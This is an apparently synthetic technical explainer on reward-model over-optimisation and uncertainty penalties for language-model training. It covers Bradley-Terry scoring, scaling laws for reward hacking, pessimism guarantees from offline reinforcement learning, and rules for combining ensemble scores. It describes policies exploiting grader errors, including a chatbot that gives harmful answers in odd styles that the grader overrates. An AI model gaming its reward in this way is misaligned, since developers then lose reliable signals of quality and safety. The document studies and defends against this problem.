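# Uncertainty-penalised reward models and how far to trust them on unfamiliar inputs

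## Learned graders, over-optimisation and the kinds of uncertainty

A learned grader is a model that scores the outputs of another model. For large language models, the best-known kind is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how much people would like the response. Another kind is a language model that acts as a judge. Developers rely on graders because training needs far more scores than human raters could supply, and because many tasks, such as giving useful advice, have no exact check.

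A grader learns from limited data, so some of its scores are wrong. The policy (the language model that developers train, or sample from, to get high scores) drifts towards responses whose scores are too high. The score then keeps rising while the true reward, the quality the score is meant to measure, stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. One remedy, taken from reinforcement learning on fixed data sets, is to lower the score wherever the grader is uncertain. Developers usually do this by training an ensemble of several graders and subtracting some measure of their disagreement. Choosing by such cautious estimates is called pessimism. How well it works depends on where a grader's errors lie and on what kind of uncertainty the penalty measures.

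### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, gives it in its standard form. The probability that people prefer response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

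P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

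*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loss constrains only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models trained on the same pairs can give the same response quite different scores. Comparing raw scores across graders requires putting them on a common baseline first.

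### Two ways to optimise against a score

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a reward model. The developer draws n responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest. The weights of the language model stay as they were, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and the usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new policy, of log(new probability / old probability). For best-of-n, the literature long gave it as

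KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same response twice, as is typical of long free text, but it can be much too high for short answers. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

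Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of responses that score well. To stop the policy from wandering too far, developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient τ sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages movement away from the starting model. The exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues also give, multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales. If the grader scores a response 0.5 too high and τ is 0.1, the response gets about 148 times the relative weight it should. The KL penalty applies to distance from the starting model whether or not the grader is reliable at that point. An uncertainty penalty is meant to be larger where the grader is likely to be wrong.

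### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers had seen over-optimisation many times before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it was expensive because tracing a curve of true quality takes a great many human labels at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and could check the gold score of any response without human labelling.

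The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β governs how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence.

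As the proxy grader grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but no simple formula related α and β to the amount of data. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

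In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping the run early, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods have optimised.

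All this is now history in one sense. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the labels had no noise. The gold model was also a reward model built much like the proxies, and Gao and colleagues themselves named the resemblance between reward models as a reason why the findings might not carry over to human judgement. But the design has lasted, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it to supply the missing law for data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they ran best-of-n up to 8,192. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

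√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to work with, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to single out better responses. With clean labels, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely (R² between 0.97 and 0.99), although for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about as well. The trend also survived noise that flipped a third of the labels. The law is a sobering one for anyone hoping to label their way out of the problem. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Aouad and colleagues, too, worked without human raters, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a policy.

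### Why picking the top score picks errors

A grader can be right on average and still mislead whoever chooses by its scores. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who estimate the value of several options without bias and pick the highest estimate should expect that option to be worth less than they estimated. In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 too high on average.

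Best-of-n does the same with responses. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate of the winner as

√(V(1 − λ)) · mₙ

V is the variance of the grader's error, and λ is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from differences in quality. The last factor, mₙ, is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. If V is 1 and λ is 0.5, the highest-scoring of a thousand responses scores about 4.6 above average, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error.

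Selection still helps in this simple case. The winner is worse than it looks, but it is better than the average response, and drawing more responses keeps improving it. Gao and colleagues likewise noted of their own curves that noise independent of quality can slow the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. Since the gold score did fall, there had to be another cause, and they attributed most of the fall to responses outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the grader extrapolates and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

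Optimisation creates its own distribution shift. Before any selection, the responses may closely resemble those the grader learned from. Keeping the top scorers, or training the policy to produce more like them, concentrates the output where scores are extreme and training examples are few. A grader's average accuracy on the old responses is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a straight-line model predicts the outcome of a treatment from its level, using data spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's average error over those data can be small, yet the level with the best predicted outcome is the top of the range, where the real outcome is zero. None of the predicted benefit is real, and the average error does not reveal this.

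How much harm over-optimisation can do under a KL penalty depends on the tails of the error distribution. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper from FAR.AI, the penalty can work if large errors become rare quickly enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones still occur at non-negligible rates, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

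### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model that gives two responses the same score predicts that people will split evenly between them. It can make this prediction for two different reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement or noise in the labels, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. If a hundred annotators compare a brisk summary with a thorough one, for example, half may prefer each. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the textbook example of a fair coin, where no amount of data improves on a forecast of 50%. Preference data contains a lot of this uncertainty. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

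A grader may also be uncertain because it lacks evidence. A reward model trained on everyday chat has little relevant training data for comparing two arguments about maritime law, even if every maritime lawyer would choose the same one. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels for comparisons like these would reduce it.

*RewardUQ* sets out a standard way to separate the two. Let p be the predicted probability that people prefer the first response, and consider all the graders that the training data leave plausible. Then

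total variance of the label = variance of p across graders + average of p(1 − p) across graders

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If two equally plausible graders both put p at 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If one puts p at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. Both cases have the same total and the same average prediction, but the second is the only one in which the data leave open which response is better.

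An uncertainty penalty should capture epistemic uncertainty. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty as well would push a policy away from any subject on which tastes differ, even if the grader had learned the balance of opinion there well. In theory, the Bradley-Terry model separates the two cleanly, because it attributes all label noise to the comparison and treats the underlying reward as a fixed number. Some researchers instead assume that the reward itself is noisy and train a model to output its variance. That variance describes noise in people's preferences, and it can be small even when the grader has almost no evidence about a response.

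### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

"Unfamiliar input" also covers two situations. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt shift, where the questions differ from those in the training data, from response shift, where the questions are similar but the answers come from a different source. For a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts, grading summaries of news articles is prompt shift, and grading a new model's summaries of Reddit posts is response shift. Users cause prompt shift by asking new things, while optimisation causes response shift because each update to the policy changes the answers being graded.

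An early experiment suggests that shifts in the responses do more damage than shifts in the prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model that picked the better of two English summaries 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when the prompts were translated into French, Spanish and German, and to 65.7% when the responses were. Translating the prompts may have had little effect because the model was grading the responses largely on their own. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, its accuracy and confidence fell less than expected.

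LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the words of the responses little by little. Under light scrambling, the model's accuracy dropped before its confidence did, so it was most overconfident on responses that were only slightly strange. Under heavy scrambling, its confidence came to match its accuracy. Random word swaps do not resemble any real shift, as the researchers acknowledged, and a policy under optimisation does not produce gibberish or suddenly switch to French. But it does move away from familiar responses in small steps, so it first produces the slightly unfamiliar kind on which this grader's confidence was least trustworthy. A survey of graders for reasoning tasks by Liu and colleagues found that many later reward models still lose accuracy when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the reasoning is in an unfamiliar format.

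## Theory: what pessimism guarantees in offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually acts, observes the reward and revises its policy, so it soon discovers when it has overrated an action. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot correct itself this way. It has to learn a policy from a fixed set of past actions and their outcomes, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without trying anything out. Training a language model against a finished reward model has the same weakness. The policy keeps generating new responses, but nobody labels them, so errors in the reward model go uncorrected and the policy can exploit them.

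### When the highest estimate has the least data behind it

Greedy choice means taking the option with the highest estimate. When all the estimates are equally precise, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate but is still a sensible pick. But greedy choice can reliably pick the wrong option when some options have far less data than others.

Suppose one response has 100 labels, which average 0.60. Twenty other responses each have a true value of 0.50 and only four labels. Individual labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value, so the standard error is 0.05 for the well-tested response and 0.25 for each of the others. The highest of the twenty other averages is typically about 0.97, so a greedy choice picks that response. Subtracting two standard errors from every average lowers that response to about 0.47 and the well-tested one to 0.50, so the well-tested response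 is chosen instead.

The margin is small, though, and the result varies with the random errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, greedy choice picks the well-tested response about once in 4,700 attempts. Subtracting two standard errors picks it 63% of the time, and subtracting three picks it 95% of the time. Two standard errors are too few because the choice is among 21 responses. The error of any one response falls within two standard errors 95.45% of the time, but all 21 errors do so at once only 38% of the time, and the highest-scoring response tends to be one whose error falls outside that range.

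Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the choice of response and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. It is the optimizer's curse, made worse by uneven amounts of data.

### The guarantee for a single choice

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the true reward of response y and r̂(y) its estimate. Suppose that a known number Γ(y) limits the error for every response:

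|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ Γ(y) for all y

The pessimistic policy picks ŷ, the response with the highest lower confidence bound r̂(y) − Γ(y). Let y* be the response that is really best. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ), because the error limit holds at ŷ

r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*), because ŷ has the highest lower bound

r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*), because the error limit holds at y*

Together these give r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ 2Γ(y*). Averaged over prompts, the pessimistic policy's reward is lower than the best policy's by at most twice the expected Γ under the best policy.

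This bound does not depend on the uncertainty of the chosen response. For greedy choice, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most Γ(y*) + Γ(ŷ), and the second term can be very large because greedy choice tends to pick poorly tested responses. In the example, with Γ set at three standard errors, the limit is 0.30 for the pessimistic choice and 0.90 for the greedy one. A pessimistic policy can therefore do well despite any number of poorly understood responses, as long as there is enough data on one good response.

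This guarantee depends on Γ bounding the reward error for all y. If r̂(ŷ) overstates the true reward by Γ(ŷ) plus an additional e, the limit on the loss becomes 2Γ(y*) + e. The policy is optimised to maximise r̂ − Γ, and a large e raises a response's score on that measure. A Γ that is right for 99% of responses may therefore be wrong for most of those the policy picks.

### Longer tasks, and what coverage means

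Jin and colleagues prove the result for tasks with H steps, where each action also affects which situations come next. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates what an action will earn from then on, subtracts Γ, and chooses the action with the highest remainder. If Γ limits the error at every step, in every situation and for every action, with probability at least 1 − ξ, then with at least that probability

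loss ≤ 2 · (Γ summed over the H steps, averaged over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet)

To use this, one needs a formula for Γ. Jin and colleagues derive one for linear problems, in which a known list of features φ determines both the average reward and the chances of moving to each next situation through linear formulas:

Γ = b · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the data

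The matrix Λ records how often each combination of features appears in the data, and Γ is small for actions that resemble many past ones. The factor b grows with the number of features and steps. If each action in each situation has its own feature, the formula reduces to b/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the data contain that action in that situation.

Because the average is taken over the best policy, the data need to contain plenty of what that policy would do, but they can cover everything else poorly. With such coverage, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. Earlier theory had mostly required data that covered all situations and actions, which real data sets rarely do. The pessimistic policy can also outperform the people or programs that produced the data, because their frequent bad actions do not harm it.

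No algorithm can do much better. Jin and colleagues show that for any method there is some linear problem and data set on which the expected loss divided by the same coverage sum is at least a fixed constant. Their upper limit matches this apart from the factor b and constants. When the data barely cover the best policy, no algorithm can find it, pessimistic or not.

### Three practical versions

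Practical methods keep the shape of the penalty and replace Γ with something a neural network can supply. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic form as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the action, u is a measure of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula. The method learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and trains the policy inside that model on the penalised reward. If λu is large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors everywhere, the penalised return never exceeds the true return, and the loss is again at most twice the expected penalty under the best policy. In practice Yu and colleagues had no such u, so they trained an ensemble whose members each predict the next situation together with a noise level, and took the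 largest predicted noise level as u. They state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set λ by hand. Later descriptions, including the textbook's, usually present the MOPO penalty as disagreement within the ensemble, which is a different quantity.

The heuristic often worked. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalised method it was built on, on 11 of 12 data sets from simulated running and hopping tasks. On the twelfth, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and imitating the recorded behaviour scored 112. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to jump but the data showed it running. MOPO averaged a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best run in the data, so the penalty did not confine the policy to behaviour in the data. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a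 MOPO-style penalty on epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides actions into known and unknown instead of increasing the penalty gradually with uncertainty. An action is known if the learned model is provably accurate there to within a set tolerance. Any unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a large negative reward. The learned policy's loss then depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. Some actions count as unknown even though the model predicts them well, because its accuracy there can't be proved. The working version doesn't try to prove accuracy and, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), marks an action as unknown when the largest disagreement between two ensemble members exceeds a threshold. Yu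 and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, which HALT prevents.

Conservative Q-learning does not use an uncertainty estimate. It learns the long-run value of each action while lowering the values of actions that are rare in the data and raising those of common ones. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the resulting values are lower bounds on the policy's true value if the policy changes slowly. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, without approximation error, the gap between the learned value and the true one is a measure of distance between the new policy and the one that produced the data. The method is therefore related to the KL penalty. It can also be too cautious. On two simulated tasks, its scores fell as the share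 of random behaviour in the data rose.

### From rewards to preferences

All of these methods learn from data in which each action comes with its reward, whereas reward models learn from comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the argument to comparisons by treating each prompt as a one-step problem with a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The features φ are fixed and known, and the weights θ are learned. In a language model, φ could be the output of the network just before its final layer, and only that layer would be trained.

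Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, gives estimated weights θ̂. Their accuracy depends on how the compared responses differed. For each comparison let z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. If φ̄ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses, the policy's pessimistic value is

θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

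The first part is the estimated reward and the second is the penalty. The factor f shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of features. When Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

The penalty uses a reference vector v because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If every response has some feature in common, no comparison can determine that feature's weight, and without v the penalty would count this harmless uncertainty against every response. Subtracting the feature vector of a typical response removes the common part. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

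The policy with the highest pessimistic value falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times f · √((φ̄* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄* − v)), where φ̄* is the best policy's φ̄. The coverage condition is that the square root stays bounded. This requires annotators to have compared responses that differ in the ways the best policy's responses differ from the reference. If the best policy doesn't meet this condition, the same guarantee holds relative to any other policy that does.

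Greedy choice has no such protection, as Zhu and colleagues show with four possible responses.

| Response | Has feature 1 | Has feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and they reveal the weight of feature 2. The remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about feature 1. C is better, but under the Bradley-Terry model there is a 27% chance that the annotator prefers B. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks A or B, at a loss of at least 1. More comparisons of A with B don't correct this, so the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many there are. The pessimistic policy penalises A and B heavily because there is so little evidence about feature 1. It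 can still choose D, whose only feature has a well-measured weight, and its loss shrinks like 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, both policies behaved as predicted.

Zhu and colleagues connect this failure with the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured, but the two are only partly alike. The four-response example needs a mistaken label, whereas Gao and colleagues' simulated labels had no noise, so their proxies must have gone wrong by extrapolating from correct labels. The example proves that greedy choice can fail with any amount of data, but it does not explain why it failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

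### Rewards that people write by hand

A reward function written by hand, like one learned from labelled data, can be reliable in some situations and not in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the value the function gives it is accidental, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava.

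Their remedy is to treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only as far as the training environment can support it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if following it earns a high true reward in the environment the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × true reward earned in training by following the stated reward)

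where k expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there and remain equally plausible. The robot then samples many plausible reward functions and takes the path that does best under the worst of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance across sampled rewards, which comes close to an ensemble penalty.

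In small grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this robot avoided lava much more reliably than a literal one, even when no feature identified lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava squares then looked like targets. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, for the same reason that Zhu and colleagues need v. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which path is best on average, but it can change which path is best in the worst case. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features from the training environment worked best.

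The robot avoids every kind of novelty, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Pessimism in general has this drawback, because a lower confidence bound can't distinguish an unfamiliar excellent response from an unfamiliar terrible one. Doing so requires new information, such as the designer's answer to a question.

### Why low training error is not enough

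*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) examines whether a developer without a valid Γ can rely on a very accurate reward model instead. It calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret, meaning a small loss relative to the best policy.

If every possible response has some probability under the training distribution, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But the error has to be small relative to the probability of the rarest response, and a language model can produce so many responses that no realistic amount of training would make it that small. For any fixed error, a training distribution is unsafe if some bad policy mostly produces responses that are rare in the training data. A reward model can then be almost perfect on the data and still give those responses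 huge scores.

The paper's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, except when the harmful answer comes in an odd style, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. There are many such styles, and if a hundred of them have no responses in common, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any training data the developer collects. With enough non-overlapping styles, every training distribution is unsafe.

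A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose the starting model uses a harmful style once in a million responses and the grader scores that style 10 points above everything else. This adds only 0.00001 to the grader's average error on the starting model's responses. With τ = 0.5, however, the optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies the style's relative probability by e²⁰, about 485 million, and so uses it more than 99% of the time. The paper proves more generally that if, for every prompt, the starting model gives a low enough probability to some bad response, there is a reward model that fits the preference data well and still yields a bad policy.

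These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution count as unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. The paper's first author, Lukas, describes the results as weak evidence about current methods. Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards could fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. Earlier work had judged such rewards only by the success of the policy trained alongside them.

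The emoji example doesn't contradict the guarantee for pessimism, because a valid Γ would be at least as large as the grader's error on that style. Low training error isn't enough to establish such a Γ, because training error is averaged over familiar responses and the guarantee needs an error bound that holds for each response separately.

### Which premises a neural grader breaks

The formula for preference data assumes that the true reward is linear in fixed features. Training a neural reward model normally changes the features as well as the final weights, so Σ no longer has a fixed meaning. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the new bound contains a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem and note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks.

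Freezing the features makes the formula computable again, but it casts doubt on the assumption that the true reward is realisable, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces it. If the features do not encode whether a citation is genuine, no weights can reward genuine citations. More comparisons still shrink the penalty without correcting this error, because the penalty reflects how much data bear on each feature, not whether a feature is missing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect inverse reward design to fail unless the rewards it considers include a good approximation to the true one.

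Poor coverage does less damage, because the guarantee still holds relative to any well-covered policy. Preference data for a language model will rarely cover the best possible responses, so the guarantee gives only a loose bound on how far the policy falls short of them. A pessimistic policy with a valid Γ may give dull responses where data are scarce, but it should not do much worse than the good responses that annotators have already compared.

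The guarantees depend on a known error bound, and a neural grader does not come with one. Developers substitute another measure of uncertainty and tune λ. Tuning can correct a measure that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is small where the error is large. Suppose the stated uncertainty is 0.1 for most responses but 0.01 for one that the grader scores a point too high, perhaps because every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. Covering that error requires a λ of 100, which subtracts 10 points from most responses but only 1 from the overrated one, so the overrated response's lead grows by 9 points.

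## How an uncertainty penalty is computed for a reward model

To penalise a reward model's uncertainty, a developer needs either several plausible scores for the same response or a formula that estimates the score's likely error. The developer also needs a rule for turning these into one conservative reward.

### Rules for combining an ensemble's scores

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_k. Let μ be their average and s² their variance, the average squared distance from μ. Developers mostly use one of four rules:

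mean: μ

minimum, or worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

mean minus standard deviation: μ − c · s

mean minus variance: μ − λ · s²

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtracted one standard deviation and also tried the median. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left c adjustable in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*.

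The mean is not pessimistic, because if one of five members overrates a response by 10 points, the policy still gains 2 points by producing it. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no parameter to tune. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can be too cautious. It also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

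The other two rules let the developer set the strength of the penalty. Doubling the spread doubles a standard-deviation penalty but quadruples a variance penalty. The variance rule also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so λ has to fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the same ranking, while c can stay the same.

### Five members and three responses

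Suppose an ensemble of five reward models scores three responses to one prompt. Response A is good. Only the fifth model scores response B too highly, while all five score response C too highly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five members | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5.0 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
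| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.40 | 2.94 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | −0.22 | 3.00 |

B wrongly has a higher mean than A because its single score of 5.0 outweighs four accurate ones. Any strong enough penalty reverses the ranking. The standard-deviation rule needs c above 0.23, and the variance rule needs λ above 0.12. At λ = 0.1, a value Coste and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, B would score 1.08 and still rank above A.

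C is the worst response but wins under every rule. The members agree as closely about C as about A, so any penalty based on the spread of their scores subtracts the same amount from both. C therefore keeps its 2-point lead even with a larger c or λ.

### Putting the members on one scale

The example assumes that a score of 1.0 is equivalent across members, but Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary additive constant in each member's scores. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A single correction for each member would therefore not remove it.

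Suppose the fifth member scores every response to this prompt 5 points lower than in the table. Its preferences are the same as before, but it now gives A −4.0 and B 0.0. The minimum becomes −4.0 for A and 0.0 for B, and the mean minus one standard deviation becomes −2.0 for A and 0.2 for B. Both rules now choose B. The comparison by means does not change, since both means fall by 1.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a centring term to the training loss:

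η · average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η small

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and the centring term depends only on their sum. Training can therefore bring the sum close to zero with little effect on the difference, so a pair with a gap of 2 ends up near +1 and −1. Each member's zero point is then the midpoint of the responses it saw in training. Members may generalise this midpoint differently to a new prompt, and that disagreement shows up as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* includes the same term and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. Graders trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant and do not need the centring term.

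Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They argue that the uncertainty of a single response's reward is not well defined, because even unlimited comparisons would not determine the constant added to it. A large spread, they argue, may only mean that the ensemble members found different but equivalent solutions. Their model instead takes the two responses being compared as input and predicts the difference in reward, so any constant cancels. A developer using ordinary reward models can get a similar effect by subtracting each member's score for a fixed reference response from its other scores, which serves the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' reference vector v.

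Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a weaker correction in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They subtract the average standard deviation over all earlier responses from each response's standard deviation. This keeps the typical penalty near zero, but it shifts the penalties of competing responses equally, so it would not stop the displaced fifth member from making B look better than A.

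### Full ensembles, separate heads and adapters

A full ensemble repeats the whole training run k times. Coste and colleagues trained five members on identical data and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The spread among such members measures only the epistemic uncertainty that comes from chance in training. If the data contain a misleading pattern, all five members learn from it. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained ensembles whose members differ in the seed used for pretraining, which comes before any training on preference data, so the members also represent text differently.

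Full ensembles take a lot of memory and compute. If each member has M parameters in its main network and L in its final layer, k members need k(M + L) parameters, and every member has to score every response during reinforcement learning. Five members with 7 billion parameters each have 35 billion in total.

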